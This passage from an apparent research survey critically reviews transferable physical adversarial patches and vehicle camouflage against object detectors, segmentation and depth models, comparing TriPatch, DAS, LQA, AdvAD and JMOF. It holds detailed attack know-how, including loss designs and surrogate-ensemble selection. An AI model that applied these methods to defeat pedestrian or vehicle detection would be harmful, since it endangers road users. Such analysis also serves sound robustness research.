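AdvPatch and T-SEA both minimise the detector's confidence scores. The detection head computes these scores by weighting the evidence in the features, and each detector has learned its own weights. Suppose the features of two detectors contain the same evidence for a person, 10 units from the outline and 10 from the clothing. The surrogate weights the outline by 0.9 and the clothing by 0.1, while the target weights each by 0.5. Without a patch, both scores are 10. A patch that removes only the outline evidence lowers the surrogate's score to 1 but the target's only to 5. If both detectors report a person above a score of 4, the patch works only on the surrogate. Removing the clothing evidence as well would lower the surrogate's score by only 1 more point, so the optimisation gains little from doing so.

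This explanation is plausible, but some attacks on final scores transfer well. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the confidence of the box that best matches the car. It improves the images used in the optimisation by reconstructing the target vehicle in 3D from images taken at many angles, relighting it and choosing difficult viewing conditions more often. The surrogate was YOLOv3, and the tests used a driving simulator. Compared with the group's previous method, the new camouflage lowered the surrogate's AP from 3.2 to 2.3 and the average AP of five unseen detectors from 18.2 to 7.7. The surrogate's AP again had almost no room to fall, so a stronger attack could explain the larger drop on the other detectors. The camouflage was much less effective against two newer models, lowering AP from 94 to 67 for GLIP and from 90 to 74 for DINO.

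The comparison in *R-PGA* also shows that the effect of paint alone can easily be mistaken for transfer. FCA, an older camouflage that covers the whole car, lowered AP by only 3 points on its own surrogate, YOLOv3, but by 22 points on Faster R-CNN. The optimisation is unlikely to have had much effect on Faster R-CNN when it had so little on the surrogate. *CNCA* (2024) found FCA only slightly more effective than a random camouflage, so much of the 22-point drop may come from the unusual paint.

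### TriPatch and its transfer matrix

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tries to improve attacks on the output by attacking more of it. Its method, TriPatch, starts from the idea that a detector can still find a person through its boxes if an attacker only lowers its scores. Apart from a term for the patch's appearance, the loss is

$$L=\lambda_1\,\overline{c_n}+\lambda_2\,\overline{\mathrm{IoU}(B_n,B^{*})\,c_n}+\lambda_3\,\overline{\phi\big(\mathrm{IoU}(B_i,B_j)-\tau\big)\,c_i c_j}$$

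Bars denote averages, c_n is the confidence of the predicted box B_n, and B* is the true box of a person. The first term lowers confidence, and the second moves confident boxes off the person. The third applies to pairs of the most confident boxes and pushes them apart when minimised, because φ increases with its argument. Boxes that overlap less are less likely to be deleted in non-maximum suppression, so more of them would survive and count as false alarms. The paper presents the third term as having the opposite effect, making boxes delete each other. TriPatch may therefore lower mAP partly by fragmenting and shifting boxes, which is Cao and colleagues' objection to mAP as a measure of hiding.

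The transfer matrix covers seven YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, again with clean scores of 100. The surrogates are on the horizontal axis according to the matrix labels, but on the vertical axis according to the text. Swapping the axes reverses the direction of transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN but doesn't change the averages within the YOLO family. The table gives the average mAP under both readings.

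| Patch and target | INRIA, by the text | INRIA, by the labels | COCO, by the text | COCO, by the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO patch on its own surrogate | 7.8 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| YOLO patch on other YOLO models | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| YOLO patch on Faster R-CNN | 35.5 | 14.4 | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| Faster R-CNN patch on YOLO models | 14.4 | 35.5 | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| Faster R-CNN patch on itself | 28.4 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

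Patches transfer well between YOLO models, losing only 5 or 6 points on average. For transfer to Faster R-CNN, the right baseline is that detector's own patch. On INRIA, the YOLO patches were either 7 points weaker than that baseline or 14 points stronger, depending on the reading. On COCO, they were 12 or 5 points weaker. The experiment has no control patch and includes only one detector outside the YOLO family, which is too few to support a general claim about transfer between architectures.

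The matrix cannot show whether attacking three outputs improves transfer, because the paper compares TriPatch with older attacks only on their own surrogates. TriPatch beat T-SEA by an average of 3 points in that comparison. Four of the eight AdvPatch scores match those in Huang and colleagues' earlier paper to two decimal places, although the two papers report different image sizes. Those scores may have been taken from the earlier paper, which would mean the comparison mixes different conditions.

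### Distracting a model's attention

If detection heads are what differ most between models, an attacker might do better to disrupt an earlier stage. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), Wang, Liu and colleagues propose an early attack of this kind, called DAS, which paints a vehicle so that the model's attention moves away from it. An attention map shows how much each part of an image contributes to the score of a class, such as "car". The method looks for connected regions of high attention and minimises

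$$L_d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{G_k}{N-N_k}$$

where K is the number of regions, G_k is the total attention in region k, N_k is its number of pixels and N is the number of pixels in the whole map. The loss falls as the regions shrink or their attention weakens. A second term keeps the paint close to a chosen picture, such as a smiley, so that people find it less suspicious.

Wang and colleagues expect the attack to transfer because different models attend to similar parts of an image. As evidence, they compare four classifiers' attention maps for a photograph of a panda. But similar maps on a clean photograph do not show that the same paint would move every model's attention. The map also depends on the gradient of the surrogate's class score, so an optimiser could find a pattern that lowers attention only in the surrogate.

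For detection, they computed attention on YOLOv4 and tested the camouflage on four other detectors, first in a simulator and then in 144 photographs of a toy car with printed stickers. The table shows how far each detector's precision score fell compared with an unpainted car, for DAS and for the best of three older attacks on that detector.

| Unseen detector | Simulated, DAS | Simulated, best older attack | Toy car, DAS | Toy car, best older attack |
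|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| SSD | 15.7 | 15.1 | 34.0 | 29.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.9 | 16.4 | 23.6 | 16.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 19.0 | 12.8 | 38.9 | 31.9 |

In the simulator, DAS had no real advantage on the two one-stage detectors but gained 6 to 8 points on the two-stage ones. This is consistent with attention attacks helping most when the target's head differs from the surrogate's, but four detectors are too few to be sure. On the toy car, DAS did better than the older attacks on all four detectors. Wang and colleagues give no scores for YOLOv4 itself, so their results don't show whether DAS transfers better or is simply a stronger attack overall.

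The picture on the car matters too. In a separate test on classifiers, Wang and colleagues left out the attention loss and kept the rest of the attack. The picture alone lowered ResNet-152's accuracy from 73.5% to 47.9%, and the complete attack lowered it to 32.5%, the largest drop in the paper. The picture alone therefore produced about 26 points of the 41-point drop. But on two of the other three classifiers, it raised accuracy.

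DAS did poorly in later comparisons. *CNCA* found that it outperformed only ordinary car paint, and attributed this mainly to the pattern covering only part of the car. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), YOLOv3 detected a car with DAS at an AP of 86.5, compared with 89.6 for an ordinary car and 63.5 for one with FCA. Attacking a shared target inside the model is evidently not enough if the pattern covers too little of the object to affect that target.

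Other groups have continued to attack attention, including Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2022) in *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention*. *Generate transferable adversarial physical camouflages* rests on the same assumption as DAS, that attention reflects something intrinsic to recognition.

### Objectives without a clear goal

An attack on final scores directly aims to make the detector miss the object, while changing features or attention is only a means to that end. The effect of a feature change depends on the angle between that change and the weights that turn features into a score, just as the effect of a transferred step depends on the angle between two models' gradients. An attacker who maximises only the size of the feature change doesn't control its direction, so a large change may barely affect the score or even make the detection more confident.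 Kong and colleagues' camouflage for Dolphins uses this kind of objective and works mainly in the white-box setting.

Distracting attention is a more specific objective than changing features, but it has a similar problem, because a model whose attention is spread over the whole image may still detect a car. Adding a term for the final scores to the loss steers the optimisation towards changing the model's output, but may overfit the attack to the surrogate's head again.

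### Attacking a transformer's queries

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, combine both kinds of objective. Their attack, LQA, uses DETR as the surrogate. A DETR-type detector splits the image features into tokens, which stand for regions of the image. In its encoder, each token i becomes a weighted average of all tokens,

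$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

where v_j is the content of token j and a_ij is the attention that token i pays to it. LQA raises the attention between the patch and the tokens inside the object's box. If the object's tokens give 60% of their attention to the patch, only 40% is left for everything else.

Earlier attacks were designed to draw attention to the patch from the whole image. Wang and colleagues argue that this is too much for one patch because object and background tokens differ so much. They add that newer transformers already concentrate their attention on objects. Attacking attention only around the object should therefore work on more architectures.

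A second term concerns the decoder, which starts from learned object queries, each of which can become one detected object. Each decoder layer adds information from the image to the query carried over from the previous layer. In DETR, the carried-over part increasingly dominates in later layers, so the image, and hence the patch, has less influence. LQA reduces the carried-over part's share. A third term shifts the final scores towards the background class.

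The table shows by how many points each attack lowered the AP of five unseen transformers on INRIA. Every attack used DETR as the surrogate. GNS is an older attack on transformers that rescales gradients to stabilise the optimisation.

| Unseen detector | AdvPatch | T-SEA | GNS | LQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-DETR | 32.7 | 36.7 | 34.4 | 64.4 |
| DAB-DETR | 26.4 | 34.6 | 37.5 | 60.4 |
| Conditional-DETR | 38.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 68.5 |
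| Deformable DETR | 36.5 | 41.3 | 45.2 | 56.6 |
| DINO | 16.7 | 18.3 | 22.1 | 38.5 |
| Average | 30.1 | 37.3 | 39.3 | 57.7 |

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues claim an improvement of about 20% over the second-best method. This refers to the 18-point lead over GNS on INRIA, which is 47% in relative terms. On COCO, they report a lead of 5 points, but their five listed results for LQA average 39.2, not the printed 33.8, which would make the lead about 10 points. T-SEA gained only 7 points over AdvPatch on INRIA and 3 on COCO, much less than in Huang and colleagues' tests, which used no transformers.

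Most of LQA's gain over AdvPatch comes from the encoder term. Adding only that term to AdvPatch raised the average drop on INRIA from 30 to 52 points, while adding only the decoder term raised it to 34. The result also depends heavily on how the terms are weighted. With equal weights for all three, the average drop was 38.4 points, slightly less than for GNS. LQA led only when the weights adapted during the optimisation, so, as with T-SEA, a detail of the optimisation made as much difference as the main idea.

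Wang and colleagues do not report how well any of the attacks worked on DETR itself, so LQA could be a stronger attack on transformers in general rather than a more transferable one. All five targets descend from DETR, and four share a ResNet-50 backbone. LQA's success on them does not show that it would transfer to a YOLO model or Faster R-CNN, which do not use object queries.

### Tests outside the computer

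DAS has the most detailed physical results of these methods, with figures for four unseen detectors, but the tests used a toy car. Lou and colleagues also tested their camouflage on a toy car, at 1:24 scale. Average AP was 6.1 points lower with it than with the best competing attack, close to the 6.6-point lead in the simulator. The simulator average includes the surrogate, so the 6.6-point lead does not measure transfer alone.

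Huang and colleagues displayed a T-SEA patch on an iPad and give an example in which YOLOv5 and SSD both miss the person, but they did not measure a success rate. In a similar test of LQA, a phone filmed a patch on a tablet. The example frames show Anchor-DETR and Deformable DETR, neither of which was used to optimise the patch, but this test also has no success rates. Wang and colleagues report that lighting, viewing angle and the material used to display the patch all had a considerable influence.

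For TriPatch, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm wide at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, with 20 trials for each of nine combinations of distance and angle. The paper reports high success rates but does not name the detector used in these trials, so they cannot count as evidence of physical transfer. *Transferable Adversarial Camouflage Attacks with Multi-layer Topology Tuning for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026), which also presents an attention-based attack, reports physical success rates by detector: 56% on Faster R-CNN, 49% on Mask R-CNN and 93% on Deformable DETR. Because these rates differ so much, physical success on one or two detectors is weak evidence of how an attack would perform on another.

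## Improving transfer with several surrogates

T-SEA imitates a group of detectors by randomly altering a single one. An ensemble attack instead uses several real detectors and looks for one pattern that fools them all. In most published comparisons, these patterns fool unseen detectors more often than patterns made with one surrogate do. Some researchers have developed more elaborate ways of combining the surrogates, but these strengthen the attack on the surrogates about as much as on other models, so it is less clear that they improve transfer itself.

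### One pattern for several detectors

An ensemble attack looks for the pattern p that minimises a weighted sum of losses,

$$L(p)=\sum_{m=1}^{N}w_m L_m(p)$$

where L_m is the attack loss on surrogate m and the weights w_m add up to 1. A pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one surrogate lowers only one term of the sum. A pattern that exploits a weakness of all the surrogates lowers every term, so the optimisation favours shared weaknesses.

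Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024) tried this with equal weights in *Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization*. They extended TACO, their earlier method for camouflaging a truck, from one surrogate to several, and tested the textures in rendered images on twelve detectors not used as surrogates. In the table, n, m and x stand for the smallest, medium and largest versions of a YOLO model.

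| Texture optimised on | Average AP of twelve unseen detectors |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random pixels) | 66.8 |
| YOLOv8x | 24.5 |
| YOLOv8n | 21.2 |
| YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m and YOLOv8x | 13.0 |
| YOLOv5n, YOLOv5m and YOLOv5x | 12.8 |
| YOLOv8n, YOLOv5m and YOLOv3 | 9.7 |

Dimitriu and colleagues stress that their best texture more than halved the AP that remained with a texture made using a single surrogate. The improvement is smaller when measured from the random texture. The drop in AP grew by about a quarter, from 46 points with YOLOv8n alone to 57 points with three surrogates. They give no results on these detectors for textures made with YOLOv5m or YOLOv3 alone, so one unusually good surrogate could account for part of the gain.

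The clearest benefit of optimising a texture on several surrogates is that it can work well on both small and large detectors, which would help an attacker a lot if they don't know the size of the target. The YOLOv8n texture reduced the AP of the smallest YOLOv5 to 2.5 and that of the largest to 15.7. The YOLOv8x texture reduced them to 23.6 and 4.9, and a texture optimised on both surrogates reduced them to 6.7 and 3.9. The smallest YOLOv8 was a slightly better surrogate on average than the largest, whereas Bayer and colleagues found that larger detectors usually make better surrogates.

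All the surrogates were YOLO models, and nobody printed the textures. The best texture was weakest against RT-DETR, which kept an AP of 27.2. It also did worse in rendered night scenes, where the average AP was 26.4, probably because it was optimised only on daytime images.

### When surrogates disagree

The weighted sum can fall even though the attack gets worse on one of the surrogates. Suppose a texture has only two adjustable values, and let g_m be the direction in which the attack on model m improves fastest. For two models, take

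$$g_1=(3,0),\qquad g_2=(-1,1)$$

With equal weights, the optimiser moves along their sum, (2, 1). The attack on model 1 improves at a rate of 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6. On model 2 the rate is −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1, so model 2 detects the object slightly better than before. The total loss still falls because the attack gains more on model 1 than it loses on model 2.

The gradients conflict, since they are 135 degrees apart, and g_1 dominates because it is about twice as long. If both had the same length, their sum would improve the attack on both models unless the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions. With three or more surrogates, equal lengths do not guarantee this, because two similar gradients can outweigh a third.

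A compromise can exist even when the gradients conflict. A step along (1, 2) would improve the attack on model 1 at a rate of 3 and on model 2 at a rate of 1, but simply adding the gradients does not find it. Training one network for several tasks raises the same problem. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), following the average gradient can harm individual tasks. The paper's method lowers the average loss while also taking into account the task that improves least at each step.

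The surrogates' gradients can conflict more as the ensemble grows. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) averaged the gradients of up to 30 image classifiers and found that these increasingly cancelled each other out, until the optimisation almost stopped. They suspect that the gradients of ordinary classifiers point in largely random directions. With simple averaging, adding surrogates still raised the success rate, but by less than with methods that favour directions on which the models agree.

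### AdvAD and its one unseen detector

An attacker could also adjust the weights during the optimisation. AdvAD, the method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, does this for a patch optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The paper bases its claim of better transfer largely on an average over three detectors, but two of these are the surrogates and only SSD was unseen. The table gives mAP on COCO and includes two variants of AdvAD that use other pairs of surrogates.

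| Patch | Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | None | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| AdvPatch | YOLOv5 | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 |
| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 28.22 | 34.41 | 40.06 |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |
| AdvAD variant | YOLOv5, SSD | 33.09 | 33.87 | 21.00 |
| AdvAD variant | Faster R-CNN, SSD | 28.15 | 28.30 | 29.03 |

On SSD, the unseen detector, AdvAD's score was 5 points lower than AdvPatch's and 8 points lower than T-SEA's (lower is better). On YOLOv5, which all three attacks used as a surrogate, AdvAD was less than 2 points better than AdvPatch. The larger gain on SSD suggests that AdvAD transfers better, but the extra surrogate may not be the only cause, because AdvAD also uses a different loss from AdvPatch.

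The results for the variants are less consistent. The patch made with YOLOv5 and SSD did no better against the unseen Faster R-CNN than AdvPatch, which needed only YOLOv5. It also did worse against YOLOv5 than the patch made with Faster R-CNN and SSD, even though YOLOv5 was unseen for the latter. Conflicting gradients could explain this. The very low score on SSD would fit SSD's gradient dominating YOLOv5's during optimisation, but the paper does not report gradients.

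AdvAD's rule for the weights is

$$w_m\leftarrow w_m-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_m}$$

followed by rescaling. In a weighted sum, the derivative with respect to w_m is simply L_m. The rule therefore takes the most weight away from the surrogate with the largest loss, which is the one the patch fools least. The paper presents this as a way to stop such models from taking over the optimisation, but the result could be a patch that gives up on difficult surrogates.

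In practice the rule had little effect. Removing it raised mAP by 0.3 on YOLOv5, 0.4 on Faster R-CNN and 0.1 on SSD. Randomly masking part of the patch helped slightly more, lowering mAP on SSD by 1.0. Including the classification part of the loss made the patch 5 points more effective against Faster R-CNN but almost 2 points less effective against SSD, so by this measure it reduced transfer. The paper gives example images from its physical tests but no success rates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on SSD would remain once the patch is printed.

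### Which surrogates, and how many

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses surrogates by the similarity of their gradients. Its method, JMOF, optimises a camouflage for a car in a driving simulator.

The cosine between gradients has a different role in an ensemble than in an attack with one surrogate. Suppose N surrogates have gradients of equal length, any two of these have a cosine of c, and each has a cosine of a with the target's gradient. A step along their average then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

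$$\cos\theta_N=a\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}}$$

With a single surrogate, the share of a small white-box step's effect that transfers is a, so the attacker wants a surrogate that resembles the target. If a = 0.2, 20% of the effect transfers. Adding a second surrogate with c = 0.1 raises the share to 27%, but adding one with c = 0.9 raises it only to 20.5%, because it contributes almost nothing new. The attacker should therefore choose surrogates that resemble the target but differ from one another.

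JMOF's selection starts with the two candidate detectors whose gradients are least similar. It then repeatedly adds the candidate whose highest gradient similarity to any detector already chosen is lowest. This produced an ensemble of YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. ConvNeXt and Swin-T are backbones, and Liu and colleagues attached the Mask R-CNN detection head to both.

Two experiments by Liu and colleagues fit the formula. When each model was used as the only surrogate, Swin-T produced a camouflage that worked better against convolutional detectors than YOLOv3's, although Swin-T is a transformer and YOLOv3 is convolutional. Swin-T's gradients were also more similar to those of the convolutional detectors than YOLOv3's were. In the second experiment, which used ensembles of two, Faster R-CNN paired with Cascade R-CNN did far worse than pairs that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Liu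 and colleagues plausibly attribute this to how similar the two R-CNNs are, but they do not report how each does alone, and both may simply be poor surrogates.

The selection rule has a weakness because it considers only c and ignores a. A badly trained detector with mostly random gradients would have a cosine near zero with every other model, so the rule would pick it early even though it would contribute nothing useful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that surrogates can be too different and mention a suitable range of similarity, but their procedure has no lower limit. An attacker can't measure a candidate's similarity to an unknown target, but could estimate it by keeping a few known detectors out of the ensemble and measuring the candidate's similarity to those.

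The cosine similarity between two detectors' gradients is also symmetric, so it cannot show which detector is the better surrogate for the other. Transfer often differs between the two directions. In *AdvSerial*, patches from Deformable DETR fooled YOLO models much more often than patches from YOLO models fooled Deformable DETR. Transfer also depends on how sensitive each target is and how well the optimisation works on each surrogate.

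JMOF improved steadily as the ensemble grew from two surrogates to four, but adding a fifth, RTMDet, helped very little. Liu and colleagues explain that the other four already covered RTMDet's gradients. We would expect the gains to shrink somewhat anyway as surrogates are added. With a = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the formula gives a transferred share of 27% for two surrogates, 35% for four and 38% for five.

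Experiments with far more models show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* drew surrogates from a pool of 64 image classifiers and tried to make other classifiers give a label of the attacker's choice. The success rate followed

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\alpha\log T+C$$

where T is the number of surrogates. Each doubling adds the same number of points, until the rate gets close to 100%. By this rule, going from four surrogates to five brings about a third of the gain from two to four. Results for small ensembles also varied a lot with the surrogates drawn, which is a reason to choose carefully when using only a few.

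These attacks used faint digital noise, but they show that using several surrogates can help attacks with a specific goal transfer, which they rarely do otherwise. GPT-4o mentioned the attacker's chosen object in 52% to 99% of cases, depending on the object, when the surrogates were twelve versions of CLIP and each pixel value could change by at most 16 out of 255. The abstract gives a success rate of over 90% for GPT-4o, which holds for cats, ships and birds but not for cars or deer. Halving the noise limit reduced the rates to between 22% and 58%.

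Diversity may matter less than how well the attack works on the surrogates. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, consider all the models that an attacker might face and split their average loss on an attacked image into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]=\big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\,f(x)$$

Here f(x) is a model's output, f̄(x) is the average output over all the models, and y is the right answer. The attacker wants a large total, which increases when the average output is further from the right answer or the models disagree more. In tests with small classifiers, the variance was about a tenth of the loss, and in some tests about a hundredth. This suggests that a diverse ensemble is of little use if the attack is weak on its members. It doesn't directly test JMOF's selection rule, because Yao and colleagues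 define diversity as disagreement between outputs, not gradients.

### Making gradients perpendicular

Once the surrogates are fixed, JMOF applies a step called orthogonal gradient alignment, which is meant to remove the conflicts between them. It replaces their gradients with mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length, kept as close as possible to the originals, so that none can cancel another or dominate the sum. *Independent Component Alignment for Multi-Task Learning* (Senushkin, Patakin and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed the same formula, apart from a scaling factor, for training one network on several tasks.

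If the gradients are the columns of a matrix G, the calculation uses the Gram matrix M, whose entries are the products of each pair of gradients:

$$M=G^{\top}G,\qquad \hat G=s\,G M^{-1/2}$$

The columns of Ĝ are the aligned gradients, and s sets their length. The optimiser moves in the direction of their sum, weighted by w. JMOF does this separately for each small region of the texture, because the gradients from two detectors may conflict on a car's doors but not on its roof.

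Liu and colleagues write that alignment turns conflicting gradients into cooperating ones. This does not guarantee progress on every model. The attack on a model improves only if the step points in a direction that its original gradient favours. The rates of improvement are

$$G^{\top}\hat G\,w=s\,M^{1/2}w$$

so with equal weights, the sum of each row of M^{1/2} shows whether the attack improves on that model. For the example above,

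$$M=\begin{pmatrix}9&-3\\-3&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{1/2}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.91&-0.73\\-0.73&1.21\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows add up to 2.18 and 0.49. Both are positive, so alignment helps both models where simple addition harmed model 2. A more extreme case gives a different result:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}100&-9\\-9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{1/2}\approx\begin{pmatrix}9.96&-0.86\\-0.86&0.51\end{pmatrix}$$

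Model 1's gradient is ten times as long as model 2's, and their cosine is −0.9. The rows add up to 9.10 and −0.35. The second sum is negative, so the attack on model 2 gets worse. This happens because the sum of the aligned gradients still conflicts with model 2's original gradient, even though the aligned gradients no longer conflict with each other. Scaling the two original gradients to equal length before adding them would have improved the attack on both models.

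Changing the weights can also solve the problem. In this example, the attack improves on both models if model 2 has a weight between about 63% and 92%. JMOF gives more weight to surrogates that are hard to fool, the opposite of AdvAD's rule, so it might reach this range if the attack were working less well on model 2 than on the other model. But the method doesn't guarantee a weight in this range at every step.

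Senushkin and colleagues prove that their version converges, but the proof concerns the weighted average loss with fixed weights and does not guarantee that every task improves at each step. JMOF changes its weights as it runs and uses a different scaling factor, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

Liu and colleagues make another claim that also depends on the scaling factor, that the steps automatically become shorter when surrogates conflict strongly. Senushkin and colleagues scale the aligned gradients by the smallest singular value of G, which shrinks when two gradients are nearly opposite. JMOF appears to use the average eigenvalue of M, which depends only on the lengths of the original gradients and not on the angles between them. By this formula, conflict alone would not shorten the steps.

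### What JMOF's ablation shows

In the simulator, JMOF still beat earlier camouflages on unseen detectors, and alignment did better than four ways of combining gradients that Liu and colleagues adapted from digital attacks. Part of JMOF's lead over the earlier camouflages came from a more realistic renderer, because those camouflages improved when Liu and colleagues optimised them again with it, although JMOF remained ahead.

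An ablation study removed one part at a time to find out what each contributes. The feature loss lowers and evens out the surrogates' internal responses to the car, much like the feature attacks in the previous section. The detection loss lowers the final scores. The attack counts as successful when a detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%.

| Version of JMOF | Surrogates | Unseen convolutional detectors | Vision transformers |
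|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.81% | 82.08% | 79.99% |
| Without the detection loss | 40.71% | 41.68% | 46.95% |
| Without the feature loss | 57.91% | 68.75% | 64.93% |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 63.67% | 67.90% | 66.45% |
| Without protection for hidden parts of the texture | 66.56% | 73.56% | 70.33% |
| Without random masking of the texture | 69.97% | 75.85% | 73.42% |

Removing the feature loss lowered the attack's success by 13.3 points on unseen convolutional detectors, 15.1 on vision transformers and 18.9 on the surrogates. Liu and colleagues conclude from the first two drops that the feature loss improves transfer. But the drop on the surrogates was the largest, so the feature loss evidently makes the whole attack stronger. If it mainly prevented overfitting to the surrogates, the unseen detectors should have benefited more than the surrogates did.

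Random masking and the protection for hidden parts also helped the surrogates slightly more than the unseen detectors. Apart from the detection loss, only the smoothness penalty helped unseen convolutional detectors more (14.2 points) than the surrogates (13.1 points). Such a small difference is weak evidence, but it would be consistent with the idea that fine detail is more specific to one model than large shapes are.

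Aligning gradients within small regions of the texture, rather than across the whole texture at once, shows the same pattern. It raised success by 13.9 points on the surrogates, 11.1 on unseen convolutional detectors and 6.3 on vision transformers.

The complete attack fooled unseen convolutional detectors more often than its own surrogates. The selection rule probably explains part of this, because it picks detectors that differ from one another and the pattern has to satisfy conflicting requirements. The surrogates may also be hard to fool for other reasons. Despite the higher rate on unseen detectors, the attack may still have lost some effectiveness in transfer. To measure any loss, Liu and colleagues would have to optimise a camouflage on each unseen detector and compare it with JMOF's.

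### A model car

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues applied the camouflage to a 1:18 model car and photographed it from various angles and distances. The success rate was 65.71% on the surrogates, 72.76% on convolutional detectors and 70.63% on vision transformers. These rates were 11.1, 9.3 and 9.4 percentage points lower than in the simulator.

JMOF therefore has digital and physical results on both surrogates and other models. Moving from the simulator to a model car weakened the attack by about the same amount on every group of detectors, so there is no sign that printing harms transfer in particular. In *APRICOT*, by contrast, patches made with Faster R-CNN and tested on RetinaNet kept a much smaller share of their effect in print than in digital images. The ensemble could explain the difference, but JMOF also covers a whole car while those patches were flat, and the two attacks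 had different goals.

The evidence has other limits. The physical success rates are averages over groups of detectors, so high rates on a few detectors could hide failures on others. A model car also lacks the size, surroundings and reflections of a real one. Liu and colleagues compare photographs of the camouflaged car with photographs of an ordinary one, but they report no success rate for a car with an unoptimised pattern, so their results don't show how much of the effect comes from unusual paint.

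In the simulator, they also put the SUV camouflage on a sports car and a minibus without optimising it again, and show examples in which it still works. This is consistent with Ju and colleagues' finding that an attack can transfer more easily between vehicle types than between models.

### Attacking segmentation and depth as well

The surrogates can include models other than detectors. Liu and colleagues combined Swin-T with KNet, a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. They measured the attack on segmentation by IoU, here the overlap between the pixels the model labels as the car and the car's true area. In every column, lower values mean a stronger attack.

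| Surrogates and method | Swin-T, AP | DINO, AP | Cascade R-CNN, AP | KNet, IoU | SAN, IoU | MaskFormer, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 93.78 | 80.67 | 89.77 | 83.80 | 84.41 | 85.14 |
| Swin-T and YOLOv3, aligned | 41.49 | 16.56 | 21.84 | 71.39 | 80.44 | 54.66 |
| Swin-T and KNet, simple sum | 57.12 | 37.42 | 41.22 | 59.35 | 77.63 | 36.57 |
| Swin-T and KNet, aligned | 46.59 | 24.16 | 28.84 | 37.91 | 63.20 | 27.05 |

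Replacing YOLOv3 with KNet made the camouflage much more effective against all three segmentation models, including the two unseen ones, and weakened the attack on the detectors by only 5 to 8 points. Even without a segmentation surrogate, the camouflage made with two detectors lowered MaskFormer's IoU by 30 points, although it hardly affected SAN. The table has no unoptimised texture for comparison, so some of the effect could again come from the paint alone.

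These are also the clearest published figures comparing JMOF's method with simple addition. JMOF's method lowered the two surrogates' scores by 11 and 21 points more than simple addition did, and the four unseen models' scores by 10 to 14 points more. The attack got stronger on all six models, but the gain was no larger on the unseen models than on the surrogates. Alignment may not account for all of the gain, because JMOF also varies the weights, while the simple sum used equal ones.

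In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues combined Swin-T with DPT, a model that estimates depth from a single image. They designed the camouflage to make the car seem to recede into the background. Compared with simple addition, alignment raised the depth error from 20.42 to 56.68 and lowered Swin-T's AP from 64.54 to 46.13. A camouflage made with two detectors caused a depth error of only 7.92, so an attack on detection does not automatically disrupt depth estimates. Liu and colleagues name no depth model other than DPT, and the AP values match those of Swin-T. The results therefore show that one texture can attack two very different surrogates at once, but not that it would mislead an unfamiliar depth model.
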